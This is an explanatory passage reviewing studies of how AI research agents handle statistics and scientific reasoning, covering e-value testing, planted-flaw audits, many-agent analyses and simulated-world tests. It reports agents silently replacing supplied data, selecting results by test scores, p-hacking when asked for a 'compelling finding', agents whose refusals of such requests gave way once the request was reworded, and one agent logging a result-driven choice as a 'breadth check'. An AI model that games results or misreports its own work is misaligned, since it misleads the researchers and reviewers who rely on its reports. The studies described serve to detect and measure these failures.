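E-values are a remedy for optional stopping. An e-value is a non-negative number computed from data, with an average of at most 1 if there is no effect. It is like the payout on a one-dollar bet against the null hypothesis (the hypothesis of no effect). If the bet is fair, a gambler has at most a 10% chance of turning one dollar into ten, regardless of how they decide when to stop. A system that multiplies the e-values from successive experiments and announces a discovery when the product reaches 1/α therefore has a false-positive rate of at most α.

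Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built this into POPPER, a system of language-model agents that tests hypotheses stated in ordinary language. One agent proposes a measurable implication of the hypothesis. A relevance checker, also a language model, rejects proposals that are not relevant to the hypothesis. Another agent writes and runs the analysis and reports a p-value. POPPER converts the p-value into an e-value with the formula e = κ × p^(κ−1), where κ is between 0 and 1.

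In one run, POPPER tested the hypothesis that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, an immune signalling protein. The figures fit κ = 0.5, which gives e = 0.5/√p. A test for physical interactions between proteins gave p = 1, so e = 0.5. A test of whether the gene's activity correlates with that of related genes gave p = 0.0088 and e = 5.3, for a running product of 2.67. The next test produced no p-value. A test of rare genetic variants then gave p = 0.00047 and e = 23, and the reported product rose to 30.78, which matches the formula if the failed test counts as another factor of 0.5. With α = 10% the threshold is 10, so POPPER accepted the hypothesis.

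The guarantee rests on three assumptions: that each implication follows from the hypothesis under test, that the agents design each test without having seen its data, and that the decision to stop depends only on results already in. POPPER enforces the second assumption by showing the design agent only the names and descriptions of the data columns. The first depends on a language model's judgment, which no theorem proves to be correct.

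Huang and colleagues tested the system on data whose columns they had shuffled to destroy any real relationship. With a nominal limit of 10%, the false-positive rates on three sets of problems were 10.3%, 8.2% and 8.5%. Fisher's method, an older way of combining p-values that assumes independent tests, gave rates of up to 31%. The e-value method itself reached 34% without the relevance checker, and 78% on one set of problems with Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model from 2024. The mathematics was the same in every case, but the weaker model presumably broke the theorem's assumptions by proposing irrelevant tests or computing invalid p-values. Newer models should meet these assumptions more often, but a user still has to check that they do. In Huang and colleagues' own analysis of failures, the most common causes were misinterpreted p-values (36%) and ineffective test designs (28%), while fabrication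 was rare (under 1%).

POPPER also controls the error for only one hypothesis at a time, so the base-rate problem remains. Its power in these tests was around 60%. If one hypothesis in ten is true and the false-positive rate is at its 10% limit, testing 1,000 hypotheses would yield about 60 true positives and 90 false ones. Huang and colleagues list control of the false discovery rate, the expected share of discoveries that are false, as future work.

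None of these methods can repair a shared instrument fault or a biased dataset. For these problems, Kamitani and Shirakawa recommend negative controls, cases in which the effect is known to be absent, such as data with shuffled labels. The system has to run its complete procedure on them, including selecting the best result, and count how often it "finds" something. A control that skips the selection step will make the procedure look safer than it is. In some fields, researchers cannot construct a clean control because they cannot remove the effect without changing something else.

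### What the theory leaves open

The derivations prove that certain errors must occur under stated assumptions. A system that reports the best of many noisy measurements without correction will, on average, overstate the true value, however intelligent the system is. How often real systems make such errors, and how large they are, depends on quantities that the theory takes as given. The share of false positives was 36% or 86% depending on how many of the tested hypotheses were true, which is rarely known for an open research question. The correlation between readings and the 99% reliability per step were also assumptions. According to Kamitani and Shirakawa, even the number of analyses a system has tried has no unique value, because it depends on which other analyses the system might have run. They ask for a record of every analysis actually performed, and would treat any count from it as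 a lower bound. To learn how often a given system goes wrong, researchers have to test it on problems where they already know the answer or can watch which procedure it follows.

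## Experiments that plant opportunities for bad research practice

Researchers can test whether a discovery system engages in bad research practice by giving it a task that includes an opportunity to do so. They run the system with and without that opportunity and keep everything else the same, so they can attribute any difference in its behaviour to the opportunity.

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah planted opportunities for four flaws: an inappropriate choice of benchmark (a standard test problem with published scores), data leakage, misuse of metrics, and post-hoc selection. They tested two open-source systems that automate machine-learning research, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. The latter wrote its code with o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025, so the results come from systems that are now old.

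Both systems worked on an invented problem called Symbolic Pattern Reasoning, in which the system has to develop a program that predicts whether a string of symbols, differing in shape and colour, obeys a hidden rule. An invented problem has no literature to recall, and its makers know the rule and control the difficulty. With a famous dataset, the underlying model might have seen the published scores and the usual methods during training, so the experimenters could not tell whether the system was making a decision or remembering one. In pilot runs for *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), Bertran, Fogliato and Wu saw some agents recall published findings instead of analysing the data.

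### Four planted flaws

In the benchmark-selection test, each system received a list of 20 benchmarks at five levels of difficulty and had to pick four. In one condition, the instructions also gave a state-of-the-art accuracy for each benchmark as the score to beat. Without these scores, The AI Scientist v2 spread its choices almost evenly over the five levels, with 18% at the easiest. With them, 47% of its choices were at the easiest level. These percentages cover only the roughly one-third of its 1,000 research plans in each condition that named a benchmark. Agent Laboratory also chose poorly, but more from carelessness than opportunism. In 82% of the runs in which it chose benchmarks, it took the first four on the list, however the list was ordered, and the figure was 80% without the scores.

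To test for data leakage, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. Even a program that had learned the rule perfectly would then match only 80% or 70% of the labels, so a score well above this ceiling suggests that the system had access to the test labels. In 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% three times and 97.5% once. In these four runs and one other, the system had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it had generated itself. This replacement, not leakage, caused the high scores. Agent Laboratory also replaced the data in two of its 20 runs. Neither of the resulting papers mentioned the replacement, and some papers by The AI Scientist v2 also omitted it.

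It is hard to prove that a system has misused real metrics, because there is often a good reason to prefer one of them. Luo and colleagues therefore invented two metrics of equal merit. One gives more weight to strings with many different shapes, the other to strings with many colours. They then mislabelled some of the test strings with the most shapes or some of those with the most colours, which lowers the score that gives those strings more weight. An opportunistic system would report whichever score was higher.

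Neither system did so consistently. Agent Laboratory reported only the shape-weighted score in all 20 runs where the instructions listed it first, even when it was the lower of the two. When the instructions listed the colour-weighted score first, it reported both scores in 17 of 20 runs and only the shape-weighted score, which was higher, in the other three. The AI Scientist v2 used neither metric in 16 of 40 runs and reported other measures instead, some of which it devised itself. Luo and colleagues found no evidence of intentional misuse, though a reader would have struggled to tell why the papers used the metrics they did.

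The experiment on post-hoc selection gave the clearest result. The test data are held out for a single use, after a system has developed its method on training and validation data. Choosing among many versions by their test scores introduces the winner's curse. Both systems use a language model to judge candidate experiments and decide which to pursue or report. Luo and colleagues gave this step five candidates that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They then reversed only the test scores, so that the best candidate on the training and validation data had the worst test score.

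| Candidate selected (200 trials per column) | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation data | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The test scores clearly drove the choice. A careful person might also distrust a method that does well in development and badly on the test, but the sound response is to get new test data. Once the same test scores are used to pick another candidate, they no longer give an unbiased estimate of its performance. The experiment does not measure how often this bias changes a published result, because Luo and colleagues forced the validation and test scores to conflict. In ordinary projects, the candidate with the best validation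 score will often have a good test score too.

### Detection from papers, logs and code

Luo and colleagues also measured how well an outside auditor could find these flaws. For each flaw, they assembled 200 projects, half of which contained it. If the systems had seldom or never produced a flaw, the researchers inserted it by hand. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged every project twice, once from the finished paper alone and once with the trace logs and code as well.

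| Flaw | Accuracy from the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the paper alone was practically useless. A better model might find more in the logs, but no model can recover omitted runs from the paper alone.

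Even with access to logs and code, the auditor caught 78% of the flawed projects but wrongly flagged 30% of the sound ones. If one project in ten were flawed, an audit of 1,000 projects would flag about 78 flawed ones and 270 sound ones. Someone would then have to check nearly 350 projects by hand, most of them sound.

Access to code also helps AI reviewers assess ordinary papers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Several praised AI reviewers for examining the code. One said a reviewer running on Gemini 3.0 had found a computational bias that nobody could have found from the manuscript alone.

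Luo and colleagues ask journals and conferences to require the complete logs and code with every AI-generated manuscript. They ask developers to release the same material, document the whole workflow and check their own systems for the four flaws. They warn that their methods may miss misconduct that leaves no trace in the logs.

### Many agents, one dataset

Flaws such as post-hoc selection are possible in much of empirical science because the same data allow many defensible analyses. Human researchers demonstrated this long before agents could analyse data. In one well-known exercise, 29 teams used the same data to examine whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, and 20 found significant evidence while nine did not.

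Several experiments from 2026 replace the human teams with AI agents. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, had 150 Claude Code agents test six hypotheses about the trading of one investment fund. The agents disagreed about as much as human teams do. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), a later account of such an experiment with 150 agents, traces most of the disagreement to a few choices of method. Agents that made the same choice differed little in how they carried it out, so the disagreement did not come from sloppy work. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) compared agents with 73 human teams that studied immigration and support for the welfare state. The methods of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, varied about as much as the human teams' methods, and Claude Code's varied more.

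This spread is useful if readers see all of it, but it becomes a problem when an agent, or its user, reports only the part that suits them. Bertran and colleagues measured how much instructions can change the result. They ran 4,946 analyses with four models on three datasets, and told every agent which quantity to estimate. Some prompts called the hypothesis plausible or implausible, some were neutral, and others asked for supporting evidence or openly encouraged p-hacking. The share of agents that declared the hypothesis supported was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the most confirmation-seeking prompt than under the most sceptical one, depending on the dataset. Merely calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made a modest difference.

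An auditing model then read the full transcript of each run. It rejected 21% to 23% of the runs under the three milder prompts, and 53% and 57% under the two confirmation-seeking prompts. Dropping the rejected runs narrowed the gap between the prompts but did not close it.

Reviewers who see only the reported analysis have less evidence to work with. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents a short statement of belief, such as a view for or against immigration, and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, fitted 100 statistical models in ten rounds and chose one to report. Agents with opposing beliefs tended to reach opposing conclusions on all four questions studied. On immigration, the gap between the two sides was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. A smaller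 gap remained when Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any real relationship.

The logs show that the two sides got nearly the same results in the first round. When a simple model linked immigration to lower support for welfare, an agent with anti-immigration views accepted the estimate, while one with pro-immigration views attributed it to differences between countries and added controls. The results drifted apart over the following rounds, and the choice of a final model widened the gap further. Yet an AI reviewer working from a summary of each reported analysis found no major error in 86% of them, and in a sample of 40, a majority of the human reviewers cleared 78% of the analyses. Each analysis was defensible by itself, but the way the agent had arrived at it was biased, and the summary did not cover that process.

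This result did not hold for newer models. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) reran the immigration experiment with the original prompts. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents reported a significant negative effect and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents reported a significant positive one, similar to the original result. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant effect that matched its assigned belief. Gunsilius and colleagues cite research by Queen and Zou in which most findings about language models shrank or vanished within 15 months of publication. The numbers from Luo and colleagues are about that old, so they may not hold for current systems either.

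### Agents asked for a compelling finding

GPT-6-Luna ignored its assigned beliefs but was easy to influence in another way. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated a randomised trial of an employment programme with 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, each measured after 6 and 12 months. The programme had no effect on any outcome. The prompt asked the agent for one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the team's next study, and let it choose the outcome, subgroup and regression details.

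A single test planned in advance would be significant in 5% of such datasets. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result in 54%, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88% and GPT-6-Luna in 98%. Testing 18 independent outcomes and keeping the best would produce a significant result in about 60%. Reaching 98% would take the equivalent of about 76 independent tests, which suggests that GPT-6-Luna also tried different subgroups and regressions. Gunsilius and colleagues also took real data from three published economics studies and added a treatment that could have no effect. GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result in 97% of these datasets.

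The agents' behavior is partly excusable because their instructions were to report a finding, explain their choice, and discuss how exploratory the finding was. A report that includes that explanation and discussion is not dishonest, but its p-value is still worthless. The request is also much milder than an instruction to p-hack, and a busy researcher could easily type something like it. An experiment of this kind cannot show how often researchers make such requests, which would have to be measured with surveys and usage records.

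Agents can be more likely to refuse blunter requests. In *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026), two coding agents analysed political-science datasets with little or no effect in them. The agents refused direct requests for significant results as scientific misconduct, but searched systematically through model specifications when the request was reworded. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), agents tried to reproduce published results. Some tasks had missing data or code, and the right answer was to say so. Prompts that nudged the agents towards confirming the original result cut the share of correct answers on these tasks from 100% to 70% for Claude Code and from 90% to 60% for Codex. Accuracy over all tasks did not fall, so an overall score would not have revealed the problem.

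An agent's own account of its choices is not reliable. In another test, Gunsilius and colleagues had GPT-6-Luna prepare a finding for a pro-immigration think tank. It ran the same regression on six welfare outcomes and picked one because "it has the clearest negative estimate". But in its log, it described the extra regressions as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision".

Gunsilius and colleagues therefore measure selection from behaviour. An agent is a program, so they can run it again on random subsamples of the data and count how often it returns to its original analysis. If p is the reported p-value, a₁ is the share of returns on subsamples where the analysis looks at least as significant as it did originally, and a₀ is the share on all other subsamples, the corrected value is

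p × a₁ / (p × a₁ + (1 − p) × a₀).

If an agent ignores the results, the two shares are equal and the correction leaves p unchanged. For the think tank's finding, p was 0.0123, and the agent returned to its analysis on 79 of 500 favourable subsamples and 32 of 500 others. The corrected value is about 0.03, so the finding remained significant. In the simulated trial, GPT-6-Luna had reported a significant result in 98% of datasets, and the correction reduced that rate to 5.1%.

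This took 640 reruns for each result, and the correction also misses real effects. When Gunsilius and colleagues added a modest true effect on employment, a test planned in advance detected it in 79% of datasets, while the corrected test, with 240 reruns, detected it in about 50%. A researcher who already knows which outcome matters is better off specifying the analysis before the agent sees the data.

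## Tests in simulated problems where the right answer is known

In a simulated problem, researchers know the rule that produces the data. They can follow an agent from its first measurement to its final answer and compare the quality of its reasoning with the result.

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains. They tested GPT-4o (2024), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) and GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. Each model ran in two simple scaffolds. In ReAct, the agent writes its reasoning and tool calls as one stream of text. In structured tool calling, it makes the calls through a separate channel in the model's interface.

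In four of the domains, the agent mainly carries out a known procedure, such as setting up a molecular simulation. One of these four uses a real atomic force microscope. In three others, the agent must work out something hidden: the structure of a molecule from its spectra, the layout of a network of resistors, or the ions in a solution. The remaining domain, planning how to synthesise a molecule, falls between these two types.

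### Identifying ions in a solution

The ion task is based on a laboratory exercise from introductory chemistry. The agent has a sample of an unknown solution and 14 tools. It can add reagents, filter off a precipitate (a solid that forms when solutions react), measure the pH, check what colour the sample turns a flame, and look up which ions are possible. Software computes each observation from thermodynamic data, so the agent can try combinations that nobody scripted. The sample is limited, and each flame test uses 1 mL. The agent then submits a list of ions, which is either right or wrong.

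An invented run shows why the task calls for testing hypotheses. Suppose the sample contains lead, but the agent guesses silver and adds a chloride solution. A white solid forms, as it would with silver, but lead also forms a white chloride, so an agent that stopped here would wrongly report silver. The agent then adds ammonia, which dissolves silver chloride but not lead chloride. The solid stays, so the agent changes its guess to lead. As a further check, it adds iodide to a fresh portion of the sample and gets the bright yellow solid typical of lead.

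Claude Sonnet 4.5 in ReAct gave the right list of ions in 60% of runs at the easiest level, with three to five common ions to choose from, and in 28% at the hardest, with 15 or more candidates. Between the same two levels, GPT-4o fell from 6% to zero and GPT-OSS from 16% to 2%. Claude succeeded in every run of a procedural task, which was to build a model of a molecule on a catalyst surface.

### From traces to graphs

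To study how the agents reasoned, Ríos-García and colleagues turned a sample of the ReAct traces into graphs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read each trace in overlapping windows of 20 messages and labelled hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments (interpretations of evidence), commitments and final answers. In a second pass, it drew arrows between these items. An arrow can show that a test led to evidence, that evidence informed or contradicted a hypothesis, or that one hypothesis was updated to another. The model had to support every item and arrow with a quotation from the trace. A program then searched the graphs for predefined patterns.

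In the invented run, the undissolved solid contradicts the silver hypothesis, and an arrow leads from silver to lead. This pattern counts as revision after refutation. If the agent had also run a flame test and never mentioned the result, no arrow would lead from that result, and the trace would count as a case of ignored evidence.

Agents ignored evidence in 68% of the traces and left a hypothesis untested in 53%. They never updated a belief in 71%, and revised a belief after it was refuted in 26%. They used several independent tests to check the same hypothesis in only 7%.

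In one trace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify a molecule from its spectra and proposed an isopropyl ester. It simulated the ester's spectrum and found a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum had three. It wrote that the molecule was not the isopropyl ester. Two messages later, it attributed the mismatch to errors in the simulation and submitted the isopropyl ester anyway.

| Share of traces with the pattern | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
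|---|---|---|---|
| Some evidence never used | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Some hypothesis never tested | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| No belief ever updated | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| Revision after refutation | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Several tests of one hypothesis | 13% | 2% | 6% |

### Reading the percentages

The 68% is the share of traces in which an agent ignored evidence at least once, not the share of evidence that agents ignored. Suppose an agent receives 20 tool results in each run and has an independent 5% chance of leaving each one unused. It would use 95% of its evidence on average, yet about 64% of its traces would count as ignoring evidence. The labelling rules also treat every tool output as evidence, even a message confirming that a file was copied. This may be why the rate was highest (82%) in the procedural domains and lowest (60%) in the domains that require hypotheses.

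The comparison between models supports the same conclusion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had by far the best scores on most tasks but also the highest rate of unused evidence. It made more tool calls than the other models, so it had more results to leave unused. The rate of revision after refutation is more informative because it was higher in the two stronger models, and clearly highest in Claude. However, longer traces also give an agent more chances to revise.

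Never updating a belief can also be reasonable. An agent whose first hypothesis is right has no reason to change it, and many procedural tasks raise no hypothesis worth revising. Agents never updated in 71% of traces. They updated at least once in the other 29%, and nearly all of these traces (26 of the 29 percentage points) include at least one belief revised after evidence refuted it.

The labelling method may exaggerate the failures. The labeller was instructed to leave out an arrow whenever it was uncertain, and evidence counts as unused, or a hypothesis as untested, when an arrow is missing. The labeller also saw the messages one window at a time, so it may have missed an agent's use of a result from much earlier in the run. Three experts checked 25 of the 626 traces and agreed with the model on 95.7% of the items, slightly more than they agreed with one another (92.6%). But they seem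 mainly to have judged whether the existing labels were correct, which is a weaker test of whether any were missing. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) reports similar agreement, 91%, between two models that labelled the same agent traces, though both models could have made the same mistakes.

The study also has two smaller problems. An appendix gives rates that conflict with the table above: 88% for unused evidence in both Claude and GPT-4o, and only 4% and 1%, respectively, for revision after refutation. When a conversation grew too long for the model, the scaffold cut earlier tool results to 100 characters, so some evidence counted as ignored may no longer have been available to the agent.

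A deeper problem is that the graphs represent what an agent wrote, which may differ from how it reached its answer. If an agent uses a result without mentioning it, the graph will show that result as unused. The graph will also show good practice if the agent settles on an answer early and writes up a tidy sequence of tests afterwards.

Ríos-García and colleagues have some evidence that does not depend on the labelling model. Two experts marked 773 traces of Claude and GPT-4o by hand, using a separate list of behaviours. They found 1,433 attempts to validate a result, but also 973 steps with wrong reasoning and 1,465 in which the agent repeated tool calls without taking in new information. So the failures are real and common in these models, although the exact percentages depend heavily on the method.

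### Models and scaffolds

Ríos-García and colleagues also estimated what determines whether an agent succeeds. They gave each model multiple-choice questions on every domain, some about facts and some about reasoning, and calculated its ability θ from the formula

P(correct answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where b is the difficulty of a question and a is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. They then used these abilities, along with the domain, the difficulty level, the scaffold and the length of the tool descriptions, to predict success on the full tasks. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variance that this model explained, the combination of domain and difficulty for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

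They conclude from this that better scaffolds alone cannot fix the failures, and that developers will have to train models to reason differently. The 1.5% is weak evidence for such a general claim. A factor's share of the variance depends on how much that factor varied, and the study compared three very different models in two very similar scaffolds. Ríos-García and colleagues acknowledge that they left out more elaborate designs, such as explicit planners or several agents that debate. The graph analysis used only ReAct traces, so it cannot show that the reasoning patterns are the same in other scaffolds.

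Newer results suggest that a scaffold can matter a lot. In November 2026 Yu and colleagues tested EpiCompass, their hypothesis-tracking scaffold described earlier. In NewtonBench, one of the benchmarks they used, an agent has to discover physical laws that differ from the real ones.

| Correct laws on NewtonBench | ReAct | EpiCompass |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 46.6% | 60.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 37.7% | 53.0% |
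| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 66.5% | 72.1% |

The choice of model made a larger difference (up to 29 percentage points within ReAct) than the scaffold, which added between 6 and 15 points. Yu and colleagues also counted how often an agent recognised conflicting evidence but failed to revise its belief. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, this happened in 15.7% of NewtonBench runs under ReAct and 9.5% under EpiCompass. Both figures are far below the 71% of traces without any update, largely because they exclude runs in which the agent had no conflict to resolve.

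### Repeated attempts

A laboratory that relies on an agent needs it to succeed consistently. Pass^k measures this as the probability that all of k independent attempts at a task succeed, whereas the more familiar pass@k is the probability that at least one does. Suppose an agent solves a task in 8 of 15 attempts. For four of those attempts picked at random, the chance that all succeeded is about 5%, and the chance that at least one did is about 97%. Pass@k is the relevant measure if someone can easily recognise the right answer among several. Otherwise, pass^k better indicates how dependable the agent would be in use.

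Ríos-García and colleagues ran 15 attempts per task and found that pass^k, the probability that k attempts all succeed, fell below 0.05 by k = 4 to 6 for ion identification and for working out molecules from spectra. A fall this steep would be expected from agents that succeed about half the time. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass^k is p^k, which reaches 0.05 at k = 4 when p is 0.47 and at k = 6 when p is 0.61. The experiment also included only tasks that agents solved between 20% and 80% of the time, so it contained no tasks that an agent always got right.

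The same experiment tested how earlier steps affect later ones. The researchers replayed part of a previous run, including its tool calls, and let an agent continue from there. In a machine-learning task, one or two steps from a successful run were enough to raise the success rate. In the ion and spectra tasks, agents improved only when they received nearly all of a successful run.

Success rates fell further when agents took over failed runs. In the ion and spectra tasks, agents that took over just before the end of a failed run succeeded at most 12% of the time. Like the agent in the liver example, they rarely recovered from a mistaken line of reasoning. Part of the drop in the ion task may have come from having too little sample left for new tests, because the replayed steps had used some of it up. In the machine-learning task, the success rate stayed at 40% or more.

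### Prior beliefs against evidence

An agent can fail to revise a belief because it cannot tell what a result implies or because it does not act on that implication. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) concerns the first cause.

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* describes a test in which models received evidence about a hypothesis, for example that a drug increases the activity of a gene. Evidence that a related drug increased the gene's activity counted as support, and evidence that it decreased the activity counted as refutation. On average, every model raised its belief in the hypothesis after supporting evidence, lowered it after refuting evidence, and changed it little after inconclusive evidence. The size of these changes varied widely between models. So models can recognise what a result implies when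 they are shown it and asked, but during a long run an agent has to notice for itself that a result bears on its hypothesis.

Strong initial beliefs may be harder to shift. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) presents a protocol in which an agent assigns each hypothesis a probability and ties every later change to a specific piece of evidence. The agent never rejected a hypothesis that started above 0.7. It may have picked good hypotheses, or the high starting probabilities may have kept it from rejecting false ones. If those probabilities were well calibrated, some of these hypotheses should turn out to be false. Ten independent hypotheses, each with a probability of 0.8, would have only about an 11% chance of all being true.

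Researchers can use simulated worlds to test whether an AI system inferred a law from data or remembered it, because they can make the familiar answer wrong. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (Chauhan, 2026) uses pairs of invented universes in which one follows a textbook law and its "twin" follows a slightly different one. In one pair, gravity weakens with the square of the distance in the textbook world and with the distance to the power 2.3 in the twin. In another, air resistance is proportional to speed in the textbook world and to speed to the power 1.6 in the twin. The agent, a version of Claude Code with scientific software, gets a table of observations with neutral variable names and has to state the law. It may find the textbook law in the textbook world by remembering it, but in the twin world memory leads to the wrong answer.

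Chauhan scored each proposed law in two ways. To test prediction, a program ran the law beyond the end of the observed data and from new starting conditions. The law passed if its error did not exceed 10% of a fixed scale in either case. To test whether the agent had recovered the mechanism, the program compared the proposed formula with the one that generated the data, treating algebraically equivalent formulas as the same.

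The two tests often gave different results. Of 20 laws that the program could read, 4 passed both tests, 7 failed both, 6 predicted well but had the wrong mechanism, and 3 had the right mechanism but predicted badly.

Air resistance produced the first kind of disagreement. All five laws for the twin world predicted well, but only one had the right exponent. In one run, the agent's analysis gave an exponent of about 1.54, close to the true 1.6, but the agent chose the familiar value of 1 because it was simpler. The resulting law still passed, with errors of 2% and 8%. Air resistance brings moving objects to rest with either exponent, so their paths look much alike.

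Gravity produced the opposite result. Four of five agents found an exponent near 2.3, but only one of the five laws passed the prediction test. Chauhan suggests that small errors built up over many orbits. Under ordinary gravity, for example, if a planet starts on a circular orbit and the agent overestimates the strength of gravity by 1%, it gets the length of each orbit wrong by about 2%. After five orbits, the predicted planet is about a tenth of an orbit away from the real one.

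A prediction test alone would have accepted the wrong law of air resistance and rejected good work on gravity. EpiCompass shows a milder mismatch between prediction and explanation. On a benchmark of simulated worlds with unfamiliar physics, it cut Gemini 3.7 Flash's prediction error from 0.121 to 0.012, but the score for the model's written explanations fell slightly, from 0.539 to 0.506.

Chauhan's study does not settle whether prior beliefs cause the failures. Only 22 of the 60 planned runs had a graded result, and two of those were in textbook worlds, too few for a comparison. Chauhan also had not finished checking whether the observations in each twin world were good enough to distinguish the two laws. If they were not, it was reasonable for an agent to choose the textbook law.

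Even in a simulated world, the right answer can be in doubt. In one family of worlds, the agent had to find a quantity that stays constant. Several agents independently found one that Chauhan had not intended, and it stayed constant to within numerical noise. Chauhan excluded this family from the conclusions about mechanisms because the problem's design was at fault.

### A right result with a wrong explanation

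In Chauhan's worlds the agent only had to state a law. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, examined the explanations that agents give for their results. Eulig argues for judging an AI scientist on three separate questions:

- Task outcome: is the result correct?
- Mechanism fidelity: is the explanation correct in all the conditions for which the agent claims it?
- Epistemic honesty: does the agent state its uncertainty and limits, and revise its beliefs when the data contradict them?

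The agents worked with a simulated detector buried in ice. A fast charged particle passing through the ice produces a flash of light, and the detector records when each photon arrives. The agents had to find out whether these arrival times can be used to distinguish muons from electrons. A muon travels in a long straight line, and its earliest photons arrive close together. An electron produces a compact shower of particles whose light is more spread out in time. The share of photons that arrive within about a nanosecond of the first is therefore one good way to distinguish them. At a distance of 10 metres, this share is 37% for muons and 17% for electrons.

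None of the five agents that received only the open question chose this measure. Three calculated something similar, the share of photons in the first 20–25% of the event's own time span. At 10 metres, this share was 92% for electrons and 69% for muons, which separates the two well. The agents explained that the electron's compact shower concentrates its light at the start.

The difference was actually due to the number of photons. A typical electron event had 114, compared with 14 for a typical muon event. With so many photons in an electron event, a few are likely to arrive very late, which stretches the time span and leaves most of the others in its first quarter. At 25 metres, where both particles produce only about four photons, the measure was 51% for both. The agents had found a real difference at 10 metres, but their explanation would have led a physicist to expect it at other distances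 too.

Eulig calls this pattern "Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism" and found it in 7 of 28 runs. The runs used four prompts. One was the open question, one prescribed a five-step procedure, one gave the good measure and the physics behind it, and one included background information that was partly false.

| Prompt | Runs with the pattern, Claude Opus 4.6 | Runs with the pattern, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro |
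|---|---|---|
| Open question | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Five-step procedure | 0 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| Good measure supplied | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Partly false background | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 |

The run with false background information shows why Eulig separates honesty from mechanism. The prompt included the false claim that electrons have the larger share of early photons. All five Claude agents checked this against their data and rejected it. One of them then tested a claim of its own less carefully. It chose a different measure, the spread of the arrival times, and justified it by saying that the muon's track alone produces a spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds, although its own table gave 6.73 nanoseconds at 10 metres.

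Eulig proposes a simple check for claims of this kind. A reviewer uses the agent's explanation to predict the result under a condition that the agent did not use to support it, such as a different distance, and compares the prediction with data from that condition. This exposed four of the seven cases, and the contradicting numbers were already in the agents' own tables. To expose the other three, in which the agents used the misleading time window, Eulig had to calculate the good measure on their data, which requires already knowing what the good measure is. An explanation can pass both checks and still be wrong. Eulig also designed the checks after classifying the runs, so their success on all seven cases is weak evidence of how well they would work on new runs.

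The three time-window cases are also open to dispute. Eulig counts an explanation as contradicted if the agent's simulated events refute it, even if the agent calculated nothing from those events that refutes it. That standard is stricter than "its own data contradict it" suggests, and all three agents based their main conclusion on another measure. Eulig did all the classification alone. Eulig presents the seven runs as proof that the pattern exists and makes no claim about how common it is.

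### Judging the process or the outcome

Ríos-García and colleagues argue that an agent's reasoning matters even when its answer is right. They hold that whether a result counts as knowledge depends on how the agent reached it, and that a finding "cannot be justified by the process that generated it" if that process ignores evidence. Their practical argument is that a right answer reached by bad reasoning gives no indication of how the agent will do on the next problem.

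*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) replies to the philosophical part. Human scientists have arrived at ideas through intuition, accidents and even dreams, and those ideas became scientific because people rigorously justified them afterwards. The same has happened with machines in mathematics, where neural networks have suggested conjectures that mathematicians then proved. Nobody needs to know how the network found the conjecture, because the proof is enough to establish it.

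This reply works well where an independent check exists, but less well when the agent supplies both the idea and its justification. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* itself warns that an AI system's stated justification may not reflect its actual reasoning. Human scientists, by contrast, have reputations to lose, and colleagues can question them. The proposed substitute is a workflow that others can observe, so they can follow the evidence for a claim wherever the idea came from.

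Eulig accepts that checking outcomes is enough when a system will work under the same conditions it was tested in. People don't need a theory of why a classifier works if it will only ever process one kind of data. Scientific claims usually cover more than the conditions tested. The misleading time window would have passed any test at 10 metres, and only data from other distances revealed the problem. On this view, a correct explanation matters because people have no outcome data for untested conditions, but can use the explanation to predict where a result will stop holding.

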